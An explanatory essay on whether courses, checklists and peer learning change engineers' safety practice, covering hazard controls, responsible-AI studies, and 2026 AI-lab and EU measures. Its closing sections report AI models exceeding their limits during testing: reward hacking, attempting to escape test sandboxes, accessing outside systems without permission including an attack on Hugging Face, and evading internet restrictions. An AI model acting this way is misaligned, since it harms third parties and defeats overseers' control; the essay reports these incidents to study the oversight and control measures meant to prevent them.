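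Penalizing a bad inspection result gives people a reason to comply, but also a reason to hide near misses, and the factory safety advisers depended on a promise that nobody would be named or blamed. Inspectors are also better at checking equipment than conversations. They can easily see whether a machine has its guard, but a surgical team can put on a good briefing for a visitor.

### The hierarchy of hazard control

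Safety specialists rank precautions by how much they depend on people behaving well. They call this ranking the hierarchy of hazard control. They advise employers to start at the top, with the precautions that depend least on behavior, and move down only when the better options aren't feasible. The hierarchy was devised for physical dangers, but it can be applied fairly easily to software. The examples below deal with an app that might leak its users' passwords.

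| Level | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Sign users in with a link sent by email, so that there are no passwords |
| Substitution | Replaces it with something less dangerous | Swap a weak algorithm for protecting passwords for a strong one |
| Engineering control | Blocks the unsafe act or contains the danger | Make the logging software delete passwords automatically |
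| Administrative control | Tells people how to work | Send engineers on a course or give code reviewers a checklist |
| Personal protective equipment | Shields the person at risk | Give users a second sign-in step, so that a stolen password isn't enough |

Courses and checklists belong on the fourth level, as do most of the habits that peer groups encourage. But a group can also recommend a measure from a higher level. For example, the Misys field engineers got their company to buy them hand carts.

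Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that the accident studies agree with the hierarchy, and add that a control works better the less it depends on someone deciding to use it. A hoist in the storeroom is equipment, but a nurse in a hurry has to choose to fetch it. A hoist fixed above every bed depends less on that choice, and a bed that raises the patient by itself depends on it even less. By the same reasoning, secure software that engineers can choose not to use is only a little better than advice.

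### When an automatic warning arrives

Many software companies use static analysis, in which a program reads code without running it and looks for likely faults. Facebook's engineers found that whether developers acted on the warnings depended on when they received them. Developers fixed hardly any of the faults when the company ran its analyser over existing code and gave them lists to fix, but they fixed most when the same kind of warning appeared as a comment on a change they had just submitted for code review.

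The developers didn't need a course in between. A developer whose change is under review still remembers the code and was going to edit it anyway, whereas an item on a list may concern code a colleague wrote two years ago. The early lists also had to reach the right person, while a comment on a developer's own change goes to her automatically.

This is a company's account of its own tool, not a randomised trial, and fixing a warning doesn't necessarily prevent a failure. But the contrast was very large. As in the code review experiment, people acted on knowledge they already had because a prompt came at a useful moment.

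A warning still leaves the decision to the developer. If too many warnings are false alarms, she will learn to dismiss them all. The company can instead refuse to accept a code change until she has dealt with the warning. This makes the warning more like a machine guard, but every false alarm then stops somebody's work.

### Software that rules out a kind of mistake

Security engineers at Google have argued for going further and removing the opportunity to make the mistake. One of their targets is SQL injection, an old and dangerous fault in programs that use databases. A program with this fault builds a command by joining its own text to something a user typed, such as a name. An attacker can type part of a command instead, and the database runs it.

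Any competent course teaches developers to keep users' text separate from the command, but it is hard to do this every time. If a company's code contains 1,000 places where the mistake is possible, and developers get each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An attacker needs only one mistake, and no realistic training programme would raise developers' accuracy much above 99.9%.

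Google's engineers therefore favour libraries, shared code that developers build on, that offer only the safe method. The database library accepts a command only if a developer wrote it in the program itself. It takes user input through a separate channel, and the database never treats that input as a command. If a developer combines the two by mistake, the program won't build. This protects developers who forget the rule or never learned it, including future hires from their first day.

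The case for this rests more on logic than on experiments, and it comes from people who built such libraries. The logic is still strong for any fault that engineers can define precisely, but weaker for other faults. No library can check in general whether a program does what its users need. Converting years of old code to a new library is also expensive. Developers need some way around the restriction for unusual cases, and if it is too easy, they will use it for ordinary ones, much as the dairy workers propped open the doors that slowed them down.

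A similar control could have caught the flipped sign at OpenAI. Before a long training run, software could score one text that people had rated highly and one they had rated badly, and block the run if the bad one scored higher. The check would take seconds and would work even when staff were tired or asleep.

### Somebody has to build the guard

Defenders of training can reply that this check is obvious only because the accident has already happened. Somebody had to notice that a sign could flip, work out how to detect it, and write the code. Controls also break, as the flap alarm on Flight 255 did. A check that rejects one weak algorithm will accept the next one until someone updates the check. A new kind of system also brings hazards that nobody has built a control for yet, so for a while the only protection is people's skill and attention.

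Dyreborg and colleagues accept part of this. They warn against concluding that training has no essential role in safety, and say only that it doesn't work without other efforts. They also found that programmes do better when they rest on good evidence about causes, which supports the defenders' case because a company can't engineer away a danger it doesn't understand.

But the reply is a good argument for teaching a few people to design and maintain controls, and for giving engineers time to study failures together so that they recognise new hazards early. It gives much less support to the training most companies buy, which is a yearly course for everyone about a mistake that the tools could prevent.

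The methods also suit different stages of dealing with a hazard. When engineers first encounter one, discussing it with colleagues may be the only way to understand it. Once they know what to look for, they can rely on a checklist item until somebody builds a working automatic check. The item can then come off the list, which helps keep the list short enough for people to read. Some items will stay permanently because they require judgement that no one can automate.

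## What happens when AI developers are given courses, checklists or peer groups?

AI companies increasingly ask their developers to consider who a system might harm, as well as whether it works. The industry calls this responsible AI work, and it covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Companies have tried to encourage it with training, checklists and networks of colleagues. Researchers have studied these efforts mostly by asking people about them, so they know much less about what developers do differently afterwards.

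### Two experiments in 161 studies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched several databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Every study had to collect evidence from people working in industry. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three questioned people in the course of their work, and only two included a controlled experiment.

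Two experiments can't show whether courses, checklists or peer groups work, so most claims about these methods in AI companies rest on what participants told researchers. A developer who says her team now tests its models for bias may be exaggerating as much as the German physicians did about disinfecting their hands, or not at all, and we can't tell which from interviews. The count leaves out some useful evidence because the reviewers excluded research on general software engineering, probably including experiments like those on code review and the code of ethics.

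Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness of responsible AI, or recognising that it exists and matters, from the skills needed to do it. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of ideas such as AI fairness as relevant to their work. In later studies, people usually knew about these ideas and could explain why they were important. Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they felt the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lack the expertise or training to do it well.

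The rise in awareness is believable, although people may also have learned what a researcher hopes to hear. The reviewers are close to their subject, since all nine have published studies that met their criteria and five work at Microsoft Research. They still call for researchers to improve the field's methods by following teams over time instead of relying on one-off interviews.

Most of the 161 studies also concern older, predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues are unsure how far the findings apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and they want more research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The literature therefore offers little direct guidance about engineers who leave a language model to train overnight.

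### Training and testing among product managers

A survey can at least show how common training is compared with the work it should lead to. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) surveyed 303 people in product management, the job of deciding what a product should do and getting it finished. All of them used generative AI at work or were building it into products.

| Action | Share who reported it |
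|---|---|
| Protected data privacy | 46.9% |
| Took training in ethical or responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Audited generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Deliberately tried to make a system misbehave (adversarial testing or red teaming) | 14.2% |
| None of the actions listed in the survey | 19.8% |

The published totals don't show how many of the people who took training also did testing. Even if everyone who reported adversarial testing had also taken a course, they would make up only a third of the trained group (14.2 ÷ 42.6), so at least two-thirds of that group reported no adversarial testing. The possible range for bias testing is too wide to be useful, since anywhere from none to 70% of the trained group could have done it.

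This does not show that the training failed. Only about half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, nearly a quarter worked in product marketing, and many were in industries such as manufacturing and retail. The researchers also counted anyone who used a chatbot at work, and someone who uses one to draft advertisements has little reason to attack it.

Respondents' employers seem to have mattered a good deal. People whose employer had a policy on generative AI were much more likely to report adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.4. Smith and colleagues describe some practices as up to 14 times more likely under favourable conditions, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 3% of people without a policy had done such testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply about 31% of people with one, or roughly ten times as many. The estimate is also imprecise,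 because only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing. A company that writes a policy probably also hires people who can test, so the policy itself may not explain the difference.

The same problem makes the courses hard to judge. Respondents whose companies had responsible AI principles had seven times the odds of having taken training. If those companies also give people more time to test, trained staff will do more testing than untrained staff even if the course taught them nothing. A company could avoid this problem by assigning course places at random, then counting how many people in each group ran a bias test over the next six months.

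Courses such as those from BlueDot Impact and ARENA are largely for people who want to enter AI safety, so the number of graduates who find safety jobs is a sensible measure of their success. It doesn't measure safety practice, because a graduate can change employer and still check models the same way, while an engineer can become much more careful in her existing job. Career figures also need a comparison group, because people who give up evenings to study AI safety may well have been heading for such jobs already. Satisfaction scores are weaker evidence still, since people can enjoy a course and go back to working as before.

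### A checklist with very large items

In 2020, Michael Madaio and three colleagues at Microsoft Research published a checklist for AI fairness. They had designed it with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Fairness work at the time mostly depended on a few enthusiasts. Practitioners thought a checklist could support them by making their concerns part of the team's procedure, but only if it fitted the way the team already worked and the company supported it. The study didn't test whether the checklist changed anyone's work.

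The fairness items take much more work than those on the surgical checklist. A nurse can confirm in seconds that a pulse oximeter is working. One fairness item asks the team to test its product with a diverse range of users and analyse the results separately for each relevant group, even if the system has already met its fairness criteria. The next asks the team to fix any potential harms it finds, or explain in writing why it can't and consider stopping. A checklist can remind a team to do this, but someone still has to fund weeks of work by several people.

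The checklist is also meant to suit any AI product, so each team has to adapt it. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would do this. Adapting the list was a job in itself. Practitioners had to persuade colleagues and deal with disagreements over who was responsible, and employers gave them little credit for the work. The discussions could still be useful, because they gave people a shared vocabulary for talking about fairness. Some surgical teams said something similar about rewriting their own checklist.

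Deng and colleagues cite this research as a sign that practitioners now adapt fairness checklists and build them into their daily work. It is weak support for that claim, because only three of the 13 participants had used this checklist before the study, and most were recruited through fairness message boards, direct emails or other participants.

Adapting a form can also go wrong. People tend to notice a blank box but are much less likely to notice that a question has been removed. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that filled in a template to document one dataset, then reused its adapted version for another that looked similar. The reused version lacked sections that turned out to be very important for the new data.

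The opposite complaint, that responsible AI tools and guidelines are too general for the work people are doing, is far more common. Researchers found this problem in more than 100 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed something designed for a particular use, industry or stage of development. A bank, for example, has to follow specific laws on fair lending and may not be allowed to collect the data that a general fairness test requires.

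Making fairness testing compulsory isn't enough. A few studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Companies in these fields often formally required the testing but rarely provided systematic support or people who knew how to do it, so it stayed improvised. Ontario's hospitals had at least been given a checklist that a trained team could complete in a few minutes.

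Research conferences use checklists too. NeurIPS, one of the largest in AI, requires authors to submit one with each paper. Readers can check an author's answers against the published paper, whereas outsiders can rarely check a company's internal forms. But a checklist completed when the paper is finished comes too late to change most of the experiments. It can get authors to report a limitation without making them more careful in their experiments, so more complete reporting would be only indirect evidence of better practice.

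### Learning from colleagues

Most people who learn about responsible AI at work seem to teach themselves. *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 16 practitioners and 24 people who had developed training or other learning materials, from 16 organisations in all. Some practitioners had taken compulsory training, but many had searched for material themselves in company archives, online courses, books, research papers and social media.

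Many people who chose their own learning material worried about whether it was reliable. What they read depended partly on whom they followed on social media. Some companies had changed their vocabulary over the years, from "fairness" to "human-centred" to "responsible" AI, so newcomers might not know which words to search for. A self-directed study group would face the same difficulties, though its members would probably notice more gaps by searching together.

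Participants also learned from one another, often in casual conversations, and some taught colleagues without having a formal teaching role. Deng and colleagues cite this study in support of mentoring and internal communities. Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025), in *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, held workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry, and describe important stages of the work as continuing opportunities to learn from others. Both studies help explain how learning happens, but neither tracked whether the learners' models or habits improved. The workshop participants were also teachers, who are not the best judges of how much their colleagues use what they teach.

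Some companies try to organise this kind of learning through champions, practitioners who promote responsible AI (RAI) work because they believe in it or because the company has given them the role. Microsoft uses "RAI champion" as a job title. Deng and colleagues found that such work used to depend on individual advocates and that companies have increasingly created official roles for it. This is some progress, but it shows only what companies have set up, and a company could appoint a champion in every team without anyone running a test.

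The factory safety advisers gave more feedback, and accidents fell, when organisers assigned them to particular groups of workers instead of letting them approach anyone. A company could test the same change in its network of champions at little cost. It could assign half of them to particular teams, then compare how many products went through a bias test before release in teams with and without an assigned champion.

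AI safety reading groups, which meet to discuss research papers, are probably the field's closest match to a self-directed peer study group. They also resemble doctors' journal clubs, for which the evidence was inconclusive. Members of a group that only reads don't try something at work and report back, which was central to the teachers' study groups that did change practice. Adding this step would take ten minutes per meeting.

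### A company that tried training, templates and coaching

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied a technology organisation that made a serious effort to introduce responsible AI. The governance team in charge of this had written templates with step-by-step instructions and prepared training modules. Team members also coached data scientists, answered questions and checked on progress. In 2023 the researchers observed about 22 hours of work, sitting in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four sessions in which a governance team member worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed staff.

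The effort had very little effect. In the project meetings the governance team was invited to, responsible AI came up once, in passing. Most data scientists ignored the assessment templates. One developer said she would use them only if the company made her. Another team filled them in after the work was done, only to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist using a different template, for describing a system's design, completed only the section on data sources, which she needed for her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation.

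When Nahar and colleagues asked one data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught people to think of AI harm as a matter of race and gender. People whose projects involved neither saw nothing to discuss and overlooked risks to privacy or safety.

The coaching of birth attendants in India changed behaviour much more, at least while it lasted. This is probably in part because the coaches asked for specific acts, such as washing hands at a particular point in a birth, and could see whether people did them. The data scientists were asked to think about harms they didn't believe existed. Neither a template nor a coach who mainly explains how to fill it in can do much to change that belief.

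The study covered only one organisation. The researchers were not allowed to record, so they relied on notes, and they could have missed informal conversations in which people took the subject more seriously. They were also there to help strengthen the governance process, so they were not entirely detached. Even so, the team that filled in its templates afterwards would have looked fully compliant in any survey of paperwork.

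### Vivid stories of harm

Nahar and colleagues concluded that data scientists needed a reason to care before another template would help. They built a system that uses a language model to write short stories about how a practitioner's own product might hurt someone. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing work on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the one employee who depends on the lift is trapped in it for hours.

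The researchers wanted stories that were concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. The system lists people the product might affect, including those its makers would probably overlook, and pairs each with a type of harm. It writes a story for each pair, then writes new ones using the first batch as examples of what to avoid. It sorts the results, keeps the more unusual ones, adds detail and selects the two most severe.

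To test the stories, the researchers needed people who were not already champions, but such people rarely volunteer for a study of responsible AI. They therefore advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general, received 291 responses, and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. The 29 practitioners they analysed still included five champions.

Each participant completed two parts of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment for one of their own projects, listing possible harms and ways to reduce them. They did the first part without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either two vivid stories or two plain ones of about the same length, which a language model had written from a single instruction.

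| Average result | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first part, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first part | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm added in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who saw the vivid stories spent twice as long on the second part as those who saw plain ones. The figure in the paper's introduction is "10 times more", which the results don't support. Reading the stories can't account for the difference, since two come to about 350 words, though people could request more. One participant read five stories and spent 31 minutes on the task. Time is also an imperfect measure of engagement, because confused people also take longer.

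Everyone did the no-story task first, so part of any improvement between the two tasks could be due to practice. That doesn't undermine the comparison between the two kinds of story, because everyone saw their stories in the second task. The new categories of harm are harder to interpret. The vivid-story system was designed to cover a range of harms and unexpected victims, so participants may have been writing down ideas from its stories. That might not matter to a manager who only wants a longer list of risks, but it would mean that the stories gave participants some of their ideas as well as motivation.

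Many participants seemed to be thinking for themselves, judging by what they said as they worked. One man who worked on code generation dismissed responsible AI at the start and spent two minutes on the first part without listing any harms. He also found the vivid stories implausible, but then conceded that his system might work worse for code written by people who don't use English. He had considered this an ordinary fault in the tool and hadn't known it counted as a responsible AI issue. In the plain-story group, several people skimmed the stories, and one asked whether he could copy and paste one into the form.

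The result also fits the code-of-ethics experiment, in which no student who recognised the Volkswagen case agreed to write the cheating software. Nahar's team assigned the stories at random, so their experiment is better evidence that a specific, surprising failure gets more attention than a general warning. However, it is evidence only about attention during a session of about an hour, with a researcher listening.

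Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants to ask whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. All six from the vivid-story group described changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly, while the three from the other group reported little or nothing. This is a reason to run a longer study but not much more, because there were so few replies, nobody checked what the six had actually done, and people who had made a change were more likely to answer an email asking about it.

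The surprise may also wear off. A team that reads two alarming stories before every release could be skimming them by the fifth release, just as Nahar's data scientists had stopped reacting to news about biased algorithms. The vivid stories were also slightly less relevant to the products than the plain ones (89% against 98%, as rated by a language model), because some were too dramatic. Managers would do better to save vivid stories for the start of a project and use real incidents from their own company where possible.

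### Time, authority or skill?

Many people in the industry would object that all these programmes address the wrong problem. They would say developers already know they should test for harm, but don't because nobody gives them the time or lets them delay a release.

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 11 of 26 practitioners who worked on responsible AI did so as volunteers, outside their official jobs. More than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give such work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams that check for bias often have to work to schedules set by the people building the product, which leaves time for only a superficial check. Some practitioners said colleagues avoided responsible AI work altogether and chose projects with better resources.

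One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees, describing the problem from a manager's side, said that promotions depended on shipping products, so stopping a launch without offering a way forward damaged someone's career. Others assumed that a different team had already approved the product. A course would not address either problem unless it changed who had to sign off.

The shortage of skill is also real, and the evidence for it goes beyond complaints. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which data scientists trusted charts meant to explain a model's decisions too much. They didn't fully understand the charts and used them to explain away suspicious model behaviour. In a 2022 study, practitioners tried to make a model fair to women by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This seldom works, because other details, such as a career break or the name of a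 college, can indicate a person's sex.

In a third study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. This is dangerous because a model can pass one fairness test and fail another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. A model selects 40 men and 20 women, all of them qualified. It passes a test of equal opportunity because it selected 80% of the qualified people in each group. But it fails a test that compares overall selection rates, since it selected 40% of all the men and only 20% of all the women. Somebody has to decide which test matters for this job and why, and extra time alone isn't enough to make that decision.

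Counting papers can't settle which shortage is worse. Interviewees may find it easier to blame their employer than to admit that they don't understand a method, and researchers who ask about obstacles will hear about whatever is frustrating people at the time. The counts do show that the two explanations are compatible, because if more than 120 of 161 papers report a lack of skill and more than 120 report a lack of support, at least 81 must report both.

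A further obstacle, seen in Nahar's organisation, is that people may not think the work applies to them. Suppose a developer will test her model properly only if she has the time and the skill and thinks it worthwhile, and half of a company's developers meet each condition. If the three conditions are unrelated, only one developer in eight will do it (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A course that gave everyone the skill would raise this to only one in four. Giving everyone the time as well would raise it to one in two. Real obstacles overlap more than this, but the example shows how even a well-taught course can produce disappointing results.

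The objection is therefore right about courses on their own, but developers need more than time. A manager can run a small trial to find out whether her developers lack training or lack time and authority. She can give a few of them a free afternoon and permission to delay a release, and ask them to test one of their own models for bias. If they do it well, they mainly lacked the time or the authority. If they just delete a column and declare the model fair, they need training.

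## What do AI laboratories and laws now require of engineers?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped training and testing that they had wanted to continue, and rewrote the procedures that staff follow before such work. Some of these changes came after AI models under test accessed outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic eventually counted four incidents of its own. Most of what outsiders know about the new procedures comes from the two companies, which have a strong interest in looking careful.

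### A month without changes

Language models train on simulated tasks, called environments, that reward a good result. If a task has a loophole, a model can collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring, engineers were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag.

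In April, months before it disclosed any incident, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Some staff rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every environment must meet. The engineers who owned the environments tested and repaired them, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before anyone could use it in training. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments during the freeze and reinstated those only after fixing them.

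The freeze gave engineers time and a specific job, and it removed the temptation to build something new. The review is harder to fake than a surgical checklist, because an environment that fails it stays out of training. But the 10% figure doesn't show whether practice improved, because Anthropic gives no comparable figure for the months before or after. A stricter search would also find more faults even if the engineers were working just as carefully.

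There is better evidence that the faults matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that its staff knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. Fixing environments therefore probably prevents some harm, whereas the coached birth attendants in India followed more of the recommended practices without any detectable benefit to patients. But Anthropic's experiment used only flawed environments, so the effect could be much smaller when only one in ten is flawed.

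The main measures in Anthropic's account fall into these categories:

| Measure | Closest method |
|---|---|
| Month-long freeze on changes to environments | Enforcement |
| New review for each repaired environment | Mandated checklist, backed by enforcement |
| Software changes that make accidental training on a model's chain of thought less likely | Engineering control |
| About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Extra staff time, with enforced exit criteria |
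| Software that blocks suspicious actions during tests | Engineering control |
| Checks that outside evaluators must make | Mandated checklist |
| Closer work between monitoring staff and the owners of environments | Peer learning, still only planned |

None of these is a training course, although the 150 engineers presumably learned a lot about security. Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. These exit criteria are better than a course's fixed end date, which normally applies whether or not anyone has improved. But they don't settle what will keep the new standard in place once the engineers return to building products.

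Anthropic had concentrated this effort on training and its own security, and good habits there had not spread to evaluations. It acknowledges that it overlooked them, especially those run by other organisations. All four incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built.

### Warnings that people dismissed

Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how many warnings were wrongly dismissed.

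This can happen to conscientious people, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed. An automated tool flags 80 of them, but also 45 (5%) of the 900 sound ones. More than a third of the 125 flags are then false, and a busy reviewer gets used to dismissing flags. If reviewers dismiss a quarter of the 80 correct flags, 20 flawed environments go back into training. The tool missed another 20, so the dismissals double the number of flawed environments that reach training, from 20 to 40.

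A course on reward hacking might help reviewers who can't recognise it, but it would do less for those who are tired of false alarms or under pressure to keep a training run supplied. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more accurate. It could also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissals, which would at least show how often reviewers wrongly dismiss flags.

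OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Doubtful cases therefore lead to a pause, whereas Anthropic's reviewers had resolved some of them in favour of carrying on. However, anyone who wants to keep a run going can still avoid a pause by calling the alert false.

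### What evaluators must check before a test

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

1. Run the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, normally without internet access, and verify the settings before every evaluation.
2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet connection.
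3. Confirm that the task can be solved, because models often look for another route when it can't.
4. State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be untrue.
5. Monitor the run continuously, and end it if the model goes outside its limits.

This checklist is better than most. The first item addresses the fault behind the four incidents, in which the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The second resembles the advice that pilots read out the actual position of the flaps, since an evaluator can't complete it without learning something about the sandbox.

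Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations with these practices in place, so it can withhold its models from a partner that refuses them. But it describes no inspections to check whether partners follow the practices they agreed to. Evaluators run some tests thousands of times, and people tend to carry out checks less faithfully when they repeat them that often. The first item would be more reliable as a script that tries to open a public web page before each run and blocks the test if the page loads.

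### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how AI companies might use safety cases, which come from other industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes applying the idea earlier, to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", meaning a standard it hopes to reach.

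People can complete a checklist by confirming that they took each step. A safety case also requires them to explain why those steps are enough, which is harder to do without thinking. It can still become a formality if the author has already decided that the run should go ahead.

OpenAI's guidelines add some enforcement. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a review by several senior people, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto a training run. The leaders responsible for the run would also answer for its safety case and the response to any incident in their performance reviews.

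If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of spotting an unsafe run and judged independently, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). In practice they would read the same document and might assume a colleague had checked the difficult part. If the second and third trusted the first, the chance would still be 50%. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi also proposes giving vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff, so that the power isn't held at only one level of management.

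The same commentary lists dissents and pre-mortems among the guidelines. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. This gives colleagues a reason to voice doubts that might otherwise look disloyal, and it is the part of the programme closest to a facilitated peer group.

Other guidelines call for engineering controls, such as pausing a training run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends storing uneditable records of what models did. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, which falls under other rules.

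OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. These reviews are another form of enforcement, provided that reviewers sometimes refuse to let a model advance. OpenAI seems willing to stop work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around internet restrictions on 20 September.

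OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, so individual research teams don't have to build their own. Someone still has to decide to give the order, which can take much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising and gave staff another 30 minutes to judge it.

### Outsiders and dissenting staff

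Anthropic's findings show why outside review is useful. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed that its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January. It also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Its staff had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which the models described the real internet as a simulation.

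Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR has at least eight weeks to examine a wide range of records and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The interviews matter for judging safety practice because a record may show that a reviewer dismissed a warning but not that her manager was waiting for the run to finish.

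OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine its models and safeguards. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety group, points out that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

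thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo has a team of six for four months. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These assessors may learn a lot about the models, but they are less able to find out whether engineers follow the new procedures when a deadline is close.

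Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees told OpenAI executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible. If this is accurate, the two employees already knew what a course would have taught them but lacked the authority to act on it.

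The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* describes a similar complaint from David Robinson, who wrote safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He blames the culture of rushing from launch to launch more than any missing rule. California has since sued the company, alleging a culture of putting growth ahead of safety. The two employees were anonymous and the lawsuit is one side of a dispute, but all three complaints concern the same weakness, which a new document alone would not correct.

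OpenAI has proposed rules that would also bind its competitors. Companies would have to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. Until someone does, a company that pauses for safety risks falling behind rivals that keep going.

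### What European law asks for

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that the people working with them had sufficient "AI literacy". This means enough skill and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. Companies had to take account of people's experience and education, and of the setting in which they would use the system.

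The European Commission accepted an internal record of courses and other guidance as evidence that a company had done this. Companies needed no certificate and did not have to test their employees' knowledge. Such a record falls below even the lowest level on the usual scale of training outcomes, because it shows that people attended a course but not that they learned anything.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed removing companies' AI literacy duty under Article 4 as part of an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission and national governments would have encouraged companies to train staff instead. European data protection authorities objected. The law passed in 2026 may differ from the proposal, so companies should go by the wording of the law. Neither the original duty nor the proposed replacement required evidence that anyone worked more safely.

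The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most powerful models undertake, among other things, to promote a healthy risk culture. The code lists examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess it have enough independence.
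- Anonymous surveys find that people feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
- People use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against those who report serious risks to the authorities.

Some of these are much better evidence than an attendance record. A company could count the reports its staff made and record what happened to each. Survey answers are self-reported and may be inaccurate, though anonymity helps. Staff may also feel free to object but still be unable to get a dangerous run stopped.

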